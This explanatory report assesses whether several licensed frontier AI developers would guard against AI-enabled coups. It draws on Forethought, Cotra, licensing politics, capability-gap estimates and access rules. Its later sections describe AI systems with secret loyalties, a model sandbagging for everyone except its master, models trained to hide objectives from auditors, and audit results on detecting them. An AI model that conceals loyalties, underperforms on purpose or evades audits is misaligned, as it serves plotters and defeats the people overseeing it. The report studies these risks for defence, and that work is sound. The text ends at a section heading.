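# Several licensed frontier AI developers as a safeguard against AI-enabled coups

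## What an AI-enabled coup is and why the number of developers might matter

A coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power by a small group. The plotters may be soldiers who remove a government, or a head of state who strips the courts and the legislature of their power to limit the office. In an AI-enabled coup, the plotters use advanced AI to do work that once needed many willing people, such as holding a capital by force, running ministries or keeping factories open. The fullest account of the danger is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, a research institute for AI strategy.

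A government could concentrate all training of the most capable AI systems in one national project, or it could license several independent companies to do it. With several companies, anyone who tried to seize power with AI might face others who had comparable tools. Forethought advises governments to avoid centralising unless they must do so to reduce other risks. It considers the risk of a coup significantly higher with a single project, but still serious even where several companies are about equally capable.

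### Why coups have needed many people

In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview with the podcast host Filan, Davidson describes how a military coup usually works. A senior officer sends battalions to occupy key buildings, threatens the people likely to object and announces over the radio that the old government has fallen. Only a small part of the army needs to join. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain why. Soldiers dread fighting one another, so each wants to end up on the winning side and acts on a guess about what the rest will do. Before the coup, everyone expects everyone else to defend the government, so even soldiers who hate it defend it. The plotters have to reverse that expectation. One common tactic is to call the top commanders to a meeting and tell them that they have all already agreed. If nobody objects, each commander takes the others'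 silence as consent.

On this account, a tenth of an army can defeat a majority that prefers the incumbent, as long as the soldiers in that majority do not know they are the majority. The plotters need most soldiers only to do nothing, but they still depend on a great many soldiers doing so, and after the takeover they need active help from the rest of society. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back because discontent was so widespread.

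An executive coup is slower. A head of state fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changes the law until no checks on their power remain. Davidson's example is Venezuela, which was a healthy democracy for decades, but which most observers regarded as authoritarian by 2020. The leader depends on officials to carry out each step. Some have scruples, and all need a justification they can repeat in public, which limits how openly the leader can grab power.

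According to Forethought, there were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Military coups are rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. Davidson thinks these countries look much less secure against executive coups, and cites Hungary's gradual loss of checks and balances.

Sufficiently capable AI would reduce each of these dependencies. If robots and drones fully replaced soldiers, they could hold a city without anyone needing to win over troops. AI systems could do the work of officials who might have refused an order or leaked it, and a ruler who could replace strikers would have little to fear from a general strike. Such labour might also be plentiful. Forethought estimates that if AI came to use computing power as efficiently as the human brain does, companies could run millions or billions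 of copies by 2030.

All of this assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design, cyber offence and political strategy, and that can also do physical work. No system that existed in April 2025 came close to this. No AI-enabled coup has taken place, so the argument is based on scenarios and the history of ordinary coups.

Davidson told Filan that a tenth of a military's AI systems would be enough for a coup if they were secretly loyal to one person and the other nine tenths defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis. In Singh's account of coups, a minority can win because others stay neutral, so AI systems that stay neutral when authorities disagree may be less safe than they sound.

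### Singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

Forethought traces the added danger to three risk factors. One is singular loyalty, meaning an AI system's open obedience to one person or small group above the law or the institution. Suppose a country in a tense standoff with a rival rushes to buy robot soldiers, and its president insists that they obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the president, and nobody settles which comes first. The robots will then carry out some illegal orders, even if nobody was planning a coup when the army bought them. It is hard to specify when a machine should refuse presidents and chief executives, because they have legitimate authority. Davidson told Filan that current US law might well allow the military to program robots simply to follow the head of state.

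Secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve someone other than its apparent user or owner. In Forethought's longest example, a chief executive replaces the company's engineers with obedient AI and orders it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the chief executive. Each generation builds the same loyalty into its successor. Eventually an army buys systems descended from these models, tests them, finds no sign of the loyalty and deploys them. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them, although in 2025 such deception was basic and easy to discover. Auditors' chances of catching a more refined version depend on how much access the developer gives them and how their own AI compares with the developer's.

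Exclusive access means that one small group can use AI far stronger than anyone else's. Forethought imagines a government that centralises AI development and reserves the best hacking tools for the president and a few senior officials. When the legislature opposes the president's plans, the president uses those tools to break into the military's AI systems, disables some of them and imposes martial law with the rest.

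Access to the most capable AI can become concentrated in fewer developers. Training could become too expensive for most organisations, one company could gain a large lead by using its AI to speed up its research, or a government could merge the developers. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever topped the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a hard test of scientific knowledge. Access can also become concentrated in fewer people within a single developer. Executives can demand versions of a model without safety restrictions or monitoring, and automation can replace the researchers who would otherwise have worked with the strongest models and noticed what the executives were doing. Keeping several developers in business addresses concentration across companies but does little about concentration within each one.

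The risk factors also reinforce one another. An openly obedient AI workforce can plant secret loyalties in the next model. A secretly loyal model can give the person it serves exclusive access to its full capabilities by underperforming for everyone else.

### Who might attempt one

An insider is someone at a developer who could misuse its systems to seize power, most likely a senior executive. Insiders start with control over how the company trains its models, but they have no army. Forethought regards them as the greatest source of risk from secret loyalties. They might also hack military systems or build their own force. In one scenario, a company has automated its whole workforce and owns a vast number of factories and robots. When the government tries to break up the company, its chief executive has the robots manufacture thousands of small drones and uses them to seize the capital city.

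Having several developers seems most useful against a plotter inside one AI company. Rival companies have no obligation to the insider. If their AI is good enough, they may be able to detect a secret loyalty planted in the insider's AI, and they can sell the government an alternative. Forethought therefore wants armed forces to develop their systems with AI from several independent projects. The state, which has police, courts and inspectors, also has strong reason to side with the rivals.

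A head of state, by contrast, lawfully commands the armed forces but has no models. They can demand access to AI on national security grounds and openly press for systems that put presidential orders first. The companies that might stand in the way depend on the same government for contracts, favourable rules and, under a licensing system, permission to operate. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic, a leading developer, a "supply chain risk". Each additional developer could refuse a president's demands, but it might also agree to them.

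Military officers who attempt a coup already command some force but have to win over or paralyse the rest. In Forethought's scenario for such a coup, an army relies on AI for strategic advice. Several companies supply it, but one product is better than the others, so most personnel use it. A few officers with clearance for advanced hacking tools break into that system and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup already has broad support. The message serves the same purpose as the radio announcement in Singh's account, but it comes from a system that soldiers already trust for advice. Having several suppliers does not prevent this, because most personnel use the same one.

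A government faction consists of officers, officials or a head of state who try to take more power than the law gives them. The distinction between a faction and an insider matters throughout this subject because rival companies can oppose an insider from outside, with the law on their side, whereas a government faction may claim legal authority to give those companies orders.

### Developers, licences and a single national project

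A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI systems at or near the highest level of capability, which rises as systems improve. The leaders in late 2026 are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In August, Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* also placed these three clearly ahead. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China also build frontier models.

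A licensed developer needs a government licence to train such systems, and the government can attach conditions to the licence or withdraw it. The US government could license all three leading developers, but as of early December 2026 no US law requires a licence. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 contains a clause against reading it as authority for mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, which ended public access to them. In July the administration cleared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress calls the result licensing in all but name. But the administration has been approving the release of models, and an insider could use a model that the company never releases to plot a coup.

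Bills before Congress differ on the same point. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model, while the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use as well. The FRONTIER Act would license outside verifiers but not the developers themselves, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar comes closest to a licence to train. Under it, a new federal department would grant companies permission to work on advanced AI, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). The bill would also ban superintelligence, a term that *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*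 (Sanders and Casar) extends to AI able to disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

A single national project, run or directed by the government, does all of a country's frontier training. Supporters of centralisation cite security and pooled computing power. In 2024, a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project (recounted in Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). In March 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, mused that building AI with human-level general ability might be better as a government project (reported in Slashdot, *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*).

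Calls for public ownership of AI companies grew over the year. In June Senator Sanders proposed taking half the stock of the largest ones for a public fund, and within days Trump said that the government might take stakes too, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*. Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) made a conditional case for nationalization in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, and Ackerman (2026) demanded seizure without compensation in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*. Others opposed public ownership. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, predicted that companies and government would fuse, and Michael Bloomberg warned of "cronyism" in a column covered by Fortune (2026). R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also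 opposed it, and Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) argued that a change of owner would not stop AI from concentrating power.

Most of these proposals concern who owns the companies rather than how many there are. If a government held half the shares of three developers, there would still be three developers, but the government would have a say inside each of them, which could weaken their ability to refuse a government faction.

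Whether several licensed developers are a safeguard therefore depends on two things. The first is whether they make it harder to seize power, given how much their systems differ in capability and whose AI the government and the army actually use. The second is whether rivals would use the power they have to stop an attempt. They might resist by refusing to take part, exposing the plot or obstructing it, despite some harm to their own interests. Or they might accommodate it by supplying the plotters, staying silent or taking the business that a more stubborn competitor had lost.

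## How close in capability rival developers must stay

If a rival developer has a system about as good as a plotter's, the plotter no longer has exclusive access to that level of capability, and the coup's targets can get help of similar quality. That makes a coup harder, but only while the rival's system stays close enough.

### What a rival's AI can do for a plotter's targets

A rival developer's model helps most directly by defending computer systems. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, compares this to police needing cars to catch criminals in cars. AI can already find a huge range of flaws in important software, so developers use it to find and repair them quickly. Suppose an insider at an AI company wants to take over an army's drones and uses the company's model to search the control software for a way in. If the army has already searched the same software with a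 rival's model of similar ability, it has probably repaired many of the flaws the insider's model would find. But the insider needs only one flaw that the army missed, so a somewhat weaker model may not protect the army.

Rivals can also detect malpractice. With several projects, more people have both the technical knowledge to expose it and a reason to do so, according to Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A rival's engineers know what a large training run or an automated hacking campaign looks like, and their AI could search network records for signs of either much faster than human investigators could.

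Rival developers' AI can advise the people a plotter wants to remove or bypass. Exclusive access to advanced AI would help a plotter plan political strategy, produce propaganda and find weaknesses in constitutional safeguards. A legislature with a comparable system could look for the same weaknesses and close them in time, and a court could use one to examine an emergency order within hours. A model some months behind may be good enough for this work, because lawyers can check its reasoning. The gap probably has to be much smaller for defending an army's software.

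The number of AI copies a rival can run matters as well as their quality. A rival with an equally good model but a tenth of the chips could run only about a tenth as many copies. Forethought expects advanced AI to work around the clock and to think so fast that one copy could do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day. At that speed, a plotter might complete a coup before the targets found another supplier, so the targets would need to be using the rival's AI before the attempt began.

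### How the same lead becomes a larger gap

A developer's lead is the time its rivals need to reach its current level. The capability gap is how much stronger its best system is than theirs. While progress is steady, leads of the same length correspond to about the same capability gap. Cotra wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of one another for a couple of years.

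Cotra argues that this changes once AI greatly speeds up AI research, because the leader then makes far more progress in a few months than before, and a rival a few months behind has a much weaker system. Cotra sees a good chance that a company with a few months' lead at that point would quickly develop AI vastly more powerful than any competitor's. The police and the army would then have to depend on that one company, and people would have to rely on its AI for protection against the same AI. Cotra uses Anthropic's model, Claude, as the example.

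Suppose two developers follow the same path, one of them three months behind, and progress becomes seven times as fast. Once both have sped up, the second developer is still three months behind, but that gap now equals 3 × 7 = 21 months of progress at the old pace. The gap grows to that size over three months, because the leader speeds up three months before its rival does. If the rival never speeds up, the gap keeps growing, and six months after the leader speeds up it equals 39 months of progress at the old pace.

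The factor of seven comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. At the later rate, loss falls by 0.039 in three months, which would have taken 21 months at the earlier rate.

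### What loss measures and what it leaves out

Loss measures how well a model predicts text. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the tester gives the model the start of a passage and records the probability it assigned to the word or word fragment that actually comes next. The tester repeats this through the text and averages the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and one quarter gives 1.39, so a lower loss means better predictions.

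Small differences in loss are hard to interpret. On OpenAI's code, the company's strongest public model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November has a loss of 0.732. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 47 and 48 per cent for the correct next fragment, and they don't measure whether either model can break into a military network.

Loss also leaves out a large part of training. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) stresses that loss does not depend on this later stage. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. According to a Chinese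 account, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on the index and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less.

Loss figures are also hard to compare between rivals because developers use different training data and divide text into fragments differently, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The factor of seven therefore describes how OpenAI's pretraining changed, not how far OpenAI is from its rivals.

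Even for OpenAI alone, a factor of seven may be too high. The estimate ranges from four to ten, depending on how METR fits the trend. *gw's Shortform* (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep fall in loss is partly OpenAI catching up, and it may not last. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly, and that METR found no matching break in two indexes of capability.

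Estimates based on what finished models can do are lower. METR found that progress on Anthropic's index had accelerated 1.9-fold since October 2025, as EconoTimes reported in *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Epoch AI, a research institute, earlier found that progress became roughly two to three times as fast when reasoning models arrived, though one of its four measures showed no acceleration. At 1.9 times the earlier pace, a three-month lead equals just under six months of earlier progress. At four times the pace it equals a year, and at ten times it equals two and a half years.

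The cause of a speed-up matters as much as its size. According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread running since 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each began to progress about twice as fast. OpenAI did so in 2024 and overtook the others, and Anthropic did so in late 2025 and caught up. On this reading, both companies gained from large-scale reinforcement learning, a method that a rival can adopt a year late. In Cotra's scenario, the leader gains from its own AI, which rivals do not have, so each improvement helps it make the next.

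There is some evidence for the kind of speed-up Cotra describes. METR attributed 80 per cent of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts the share below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive also has good reason to buy them more computing power. On either estimate AI contributed substantially to the speed-up, but neither shows whether the leader will pull away from its rivals.

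### How far apart developers were in late 2026

The leading companies' public models were close in capability. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Neon third in November, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A different Google model had ranked first three weeks earlier.

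Unreleased models are at least as important, since an insider would use the strongest model available inside the company. Kaplan's post gave scores for three unreleased Anthropic models. The table compares two of them with the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It converts points to months at about 29 points a year, the recent trend on Anthropic's index that dprkay (2026) used in *dprkay's Shortform*.

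| Model | Status | Score | Months behind the top model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's November model | unreleased | 186.3 | 0 |
| Anthropic's September model | unreleased | 181.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | public | 179.4 | 2.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | public | 176.4 | 4.1 |

Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal settings but OpenAI's in their public settings, and it had no score for OpenAI's unreleased November model, so the gap between the companies may be smaller than it looks. The comparison between Anthropic's internal and public models is more reliable. In September, Anthropic had a model stronger than any it had released by early December, and its staff now use one about three months ahead of its best public model.

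OpenAI's figures put the unreleased model's loss 0.029 below that of GPT-6.2 Astra. That gap amounts to a lead of a little over two months at the pace of improvement since February 2026, but would have been a lead of about 16 months at the pace of 2022 to 2025.

Outsiders know these figures because two companies chose to publish them. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the company's figures give competitors a clearer picture of where it stands, but he thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify publishing them. Secrecy remains common. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators a high level of access but then removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it was confidential and could speed up other developers.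 If a rival does not know how far behind it is, it cannot judge whether its defences are good enough.

Anyone with enough chips can have at least the capability of the best open-weight model, because its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted how many days open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. A US court or army that relied on open-weight models but would not trust a Chinese one would therefore be about six months behind the best closed model on the market, and further behind the unreleased ones.

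Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the usual lag of open models behind closed ones at about four months on two separate measures. One is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. At the current rate of growth, a lag of 4.4 months means closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as those open models can handle.

### Whether equal computing power would keep developers level

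Kaplan's figures suggest that a government could not keep its licensed developers close in capability just by giving them similar amounts of computing power. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. In recent years, better algorithms have contributed more to capability than larger training runs have. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one run.

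The claim is only about most models, and Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more compute. But the comparison between companies supports the same conclusion as Kaplan's figures. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, although it cannot see their data, as IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If he is right, Anthropic would get a stronger model than its rivals from the same chips.

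Equal shares of computing power for research, as opposed to single training runs, might do more. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Tadepalli uses a simple model by Ryan Greenblatt to show how it combines with labour:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

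Suppose two developers have the same research compute, but one has AI that does ten times as much useful research work. That developer would progress 10^0.55, or about 3.5, times as fast, and its rival would need roughly 17 times as much research compute to keep up. The exponents are assumptions, so these numbers are only illustrative. But they show why equal chips do not guarantee equal progress once AI does much of the research. The AI workers also run on chips, so the developer with more efficient models gets more research work from the same number of them.

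Developers have probably stayed close so far because methods spread. Open-weight developers could hardly stay within about four months of closed models if they had to discover everything themselves. Employees carry ideas from one company to another, and a published result can save a rival months of work. If AI inside one company makes most of the discoveries and few people see them, rivals will have less to learn from.

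### Selling the models that companies use internally

Cotra proposes that an AI company should have to sell to outsiders any model it uses internally. Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to sell its November model or stop its staff from using it. Either choice would have closed the nearly seven-point gap between the company and its customers.

The rule addresses exclusive access directly, without requiring rivals to be equally good at research. If one company pulls far ahead, legislatures, armies and competitors can still buy what it has. But a company could defeat the rule by setting a price that few could pay, limiting how much each customer used, or selling a version that refuses to look for security flaws while its executives use one that will. Requiring it to sell the unrestricted version to everyone would give criminals the same hacking tools. A narrower rule could require it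 to supply that version to vetted defenders only. Forethought recommends a similar approach, in which developers share capabilities with several independent stakeholders.

The rule would let a coup's targets buy a model as strong as the plotter's, but they would still depend on the plotter's company, which controls it. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, an insider can cut off access at the start of a coup, and the model might carry a secret loyalty. Cotra pairs the rule with a requirement that models obey the law rather than the company, and wants a third party to verify compliance with both. Anthropic and OpenAI have each agreed to host independent evaluators with access similar to that of employees. These evaluators could test unreleased models and might also check who uses them.

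A government faction could also gain exclusive access to a model. Officials could stop a company from selling it, as they did with two Anthropic models in June 2026, but keep using it themselves. To prevent that, the rule would have to cover models the government uses as well as those companies use.

### Cheap access to models that are nearly the best

Competition already gives many people cheap access to strong models. Forethought argues that rival companies have a very strong incentive to sell better products sooner, to more people and at lower prices. A single project could also sell access, but its leaders could reverse that policy, whereas a company that falls behind its competitors loses customers. According to Mozilla's September figures, the best open-weight model scored three points below the leading closed model on Artificial Analysis's index and cost 60 per cent as much.

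Open weights have an advantage over models sold as a service, because nobody can switch off a copy that a court or a newspaper runs on its own machines. They would help most with tasks that allow for some delay, such as legal advice or checking official claims. A delay of 93 days may already be too long for defending software against the newest model. That is about the three-month lead in the earlier illustration, and if progress were seven times faster, it would equal about 21 months of progress at the previous pace.

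Companies' incentive to sell their best models could also weaken. They sell them today because they need revenue and fear losing customers. If a model became more valuable for speeding up a company's own research than for sale, the company might keep it to itself or reserve its limited chips for internal use. Outsiders would most need access at that point, so a government could not safely rely on the market to provide it.

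### Selling weights to rivals

A stronger rule would make the leader sell its rivals the weights of slightly weaker models. The rivals could run and study these on their own machines, so the leader couldn't cut off their access. One version would cover models trained with at most a tenth of the effective compute used for the leader's best model. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, so doubling the algorithms' efficiency counts the same as doubling the number of chips.

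How long a lead this leaves depends on the speed of progress. If effective compute grows g-fold a year, it grows by a factor of g^t in t years. The leader's lead is the time it took to grow tenfold, so g^t = 10 and t = ln 10 / ln g years. In months, the lead is

12 × ln 10 / ln g

This is about 15 months if effective compute grows sixfold a year, and 4 months if it grows a thousandfold. The formula leaves out the time rivals need to put the weights to use and assumes they have no better model of their own.

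A rule based on a model's age would have the opposite effect. Suppose the leader had to sell the weights of any model more than six months old. As progress sped up, the delay would stay at six months, but the capability gap would grow.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Lead under the tenfold rule | Gap in effective compute under a six-month rule |
|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 15 months | 2.4-fold |
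| 10-fold | 12 months | 3.2-fold |
| 100-fold | 6 months | 10-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 4 months | 32-fold |

The tenfold rule is therefore the laxer of the two rules when progress is slow and the stricter when progress is fast, which is when Cotra's problem arises. It still might not be strict enough, because a tenfold difference in effective compute may make little difference to most work but determine whether a model can find the one flaw that matters. Rivals would also need enough chips to run the models. A company that has to hand over its work has less reason to pay for it, though selling the work at a fair price would reduce that problem.

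Enforcing the rule would be difficult, since nobody can measure effective compute directly. Counting operations misses improvements in algorithms, and loss misses gains from reinforcement learning. A leader could also make its best model seem weaker than it is, so that fewer of its older models counted as ten times below it. Kaplan warns that developers can make loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, for instance by changing how they end a training run. Kaplan prefers broad tests of finished models, because a company that deliberately did badly on them would have to sell a worse product or lie. That safeguard is weaker for models the company does not sell, so here too inspectors would need access to internal models.

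### Less time for safety work

All these measures bring developers closer together in capability, which Cotra accepts makes it more likely that AI escapes human control. A company with a comfortable lead can use part of that lead to make its AI safe, but in a tighter race each company has less time to check whether its models do what it intends. Cotra also doubts that anyone could engineer a precise balance between companies. For both reasons, Cotra prefers rules about access and loyalty to trying to keep several companies equally capable.

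Forethought replies that regulation can reduce the pressure to race without merging the developers. Competition can also improve safety, because rivals examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look more responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference. Forethought does not claim to know whether these effects outweigh the pressure to race. Scrutiny from rivals and demand from customers are less likely to improve the safety of an internal model that neither group has seen.

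Events in late 2026 give the reply some support. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. But six weeks would use up a large part of a three- or four-month lead, and the same delay would put a company that was level with its rivals behind them. To avoid this problem, Pachocki has proposed that developers adopt common limits on loss and other measures, and not pass each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

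A common limit could serve both aims. The leader would stop when it reached the limit and have time for safety work while its rivals caught up. Pachocki's version is voluntary, but a government could make the limit a condition of every developer's licence, so that no company would be overtaken while it waited. The limit would have to apply to internal models. Otherwise a developer could hold back its products, keep improving its AI in private and get further ahead of its rivals.

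## How rivals' AI could check one another in government and the military

A government that buys AI from several developers can have one developer's experts and models examine another's system for secret loyalties before officials or soldiers rely on it. It can also divide its purchases, so that an insider who has corrupted one developer's systems controls only part of what the government and military use. Dividing purchases limits the damage from a secret loyalty that auditors miss, and audits can show whether systems from different developers share a hidden fault.

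Both matter more as governments use more AI. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites a survey in which 64 per cent of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. It opens with a scenario set in late 2028, when a handful of coding models write nearly all new American software and Chinese intelligence officers corrupt one of them. Banks, defence contractors and government agencies install software containing the flaws it introduces. The developer discovers the problem nine months later, and by then nobody can tell the safe code from the rest. An insider who corrupted their own company's model could reach the same systems without having to break in.

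Banerjee and Aarne think that current models lack the intelligence and independence to scheme on someone's behalf, but that this could change soon. Researchers have therefore planted simpler hidden behaviours in models and tested whether auditors could find them.

### How well auditors find hidden objectives

An alignment audit investigates whether a model has hidden objectives. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes an influential trial of such audits. The researchers gave a model the objective of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers, and trained it not to reveal this. Four teams then examined the model without knowing the objective, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

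The auditors' success depended on what they could examine. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that asking the model directly never revealed its hidden objective under realistic conditions, but auditors could recover it with sparse autoencoders. These tools separate the activity inside a model into patterns that people can interpret. They require the model's weights, so a rival with an ordinary customer's access could not use them. The trial also involved only four teams and one model, whose hidden objective had nothing to do with loyalty to a person.

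AI agents can repeat such an audit far more often than human teams can. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic's researchers had an agent play an auditing game of this kind, and it won 13 per cent of the time under standard settings. According to the researchers' summary of the paper, a second agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours by holding hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel.

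Sheshadri and colleagues ran a larger test on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One was a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right. When the agent could only chat with the model, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. With the best tool, which had another AI write varied passages for the model to continue, it succeeded in 58.0 per cent. The average success rate was 22.2 per cent on the group of models that proved hardest to audit. These rates cover all 14 behaviours, and they overstate how useful the agent would be in practice, because a real auditor could hardly make ten different accusations against a supplier.

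Access to the models' internals helped less in this test than the trial by Marks and colleagues would suggest. On one group of easier models, tools that used this access raised the agent's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models trained more strongly not to confess, the agent's success rate was three to four percentage points lower with these tools than without them. A technique meant to make models more honest cut overall success to 22.3 per cent, because the models often admitted to faults they did not have and the agent followed false leads. Auditors with full access can use more methods, but they still need to know which ones are reliable.

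With several developers, more than one can audit the same system. If two independent audits each had a 35.5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.645², or about 58 per cent. For the hardest models, the figure would be about 39 per cent. In practice a second audit would help less than this, because auditors who use similar methods tend to miss the same things. On the hardest models, the auditing agent did worse with nine of the twelve tools than it did by chatting alone.

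### Results on secret loyalties

Lamerton and Roger tested the detection of secret loyalties specifically. Their models favoured one politician, but only in narrow circumstances. They tried five fixed techniques, such as asking direct questions and starting an answer for the model to finish, and varied how much the auditor knew. No technique detected the loyalty when the auditor did not know whom the model served, even if the auditor knew what activated it. This held across 3,150 answers, with 30 for each combination of the five techniques, seven models and three levels of knowledge.

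Once auditors knew the politician's name, their best detection rate was 17 per cent, which they got by questioning one of the models directly. Most other combinations stayed at or near zero. But auditors can ask repeatedly, and if each answer had an independent 17 per cent chance of exposing the loyalty, ten answers would expose it about 84 per cent of the time. The true figure would probably be lower, because a model tends to answer similar questions in similar ways.

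This matters for coups because there are few suspects. An auditor who fears an insider plot can test for loyalty to the chief executive, the founders and a few senior engineers, and one who fears a government faction can add the head of state. Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, regard this as an advantage for defenders, because a secret loyalty always favours a particular person or organisation.

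One way to use the list is to give a model the same task many times and change only the name. In July 2026 a participant in a weekend research contest tried this on a small model with a planted loyalty and described the result in *A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI*. The model denied any loyalty when asked, but in matched business and legal scenarios it recommended strict scrutiny for one company and made excuses for the other. The evidence comes from a single model and a few days' work. Lamerton and Roger got a weaker result when they swapped in four other politicians. Their fixed techniques produced loyal behaviour 18 per cent of the time for the right politician and 4 to 8 per cent for the others, but only when the auditor also knew what activated the loyalty.

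Training data gave auditors better evidence. When Lamerton and Roger had an AI model read samples of the data, it picked out suspicious conversations even when they were a small share of the total, though less precisely as the share fell. But *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (2026) warns that harmless-looking data can also pass on hidden traits, so this method won't catch everything.

Auditors do much better when a model doesn't try to hide what it is doing. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person and an auditing agent examined two harmless models and three that openly sabotaged Anthropic. They identified all three saboteurs and accused neither of the harmless models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a worse result with concealment, in a game that Britain's AI Security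 Institute ran between two of its own teams. One team trained five models, some of which did worse on tests than they could have, and gave them odd habits to distract investigators. The other team could not reliably tell which models were hiding their abilities. The second result is more relevant to coups, because an insider planning one would want a model that conceals its loyalty.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tested in 2025

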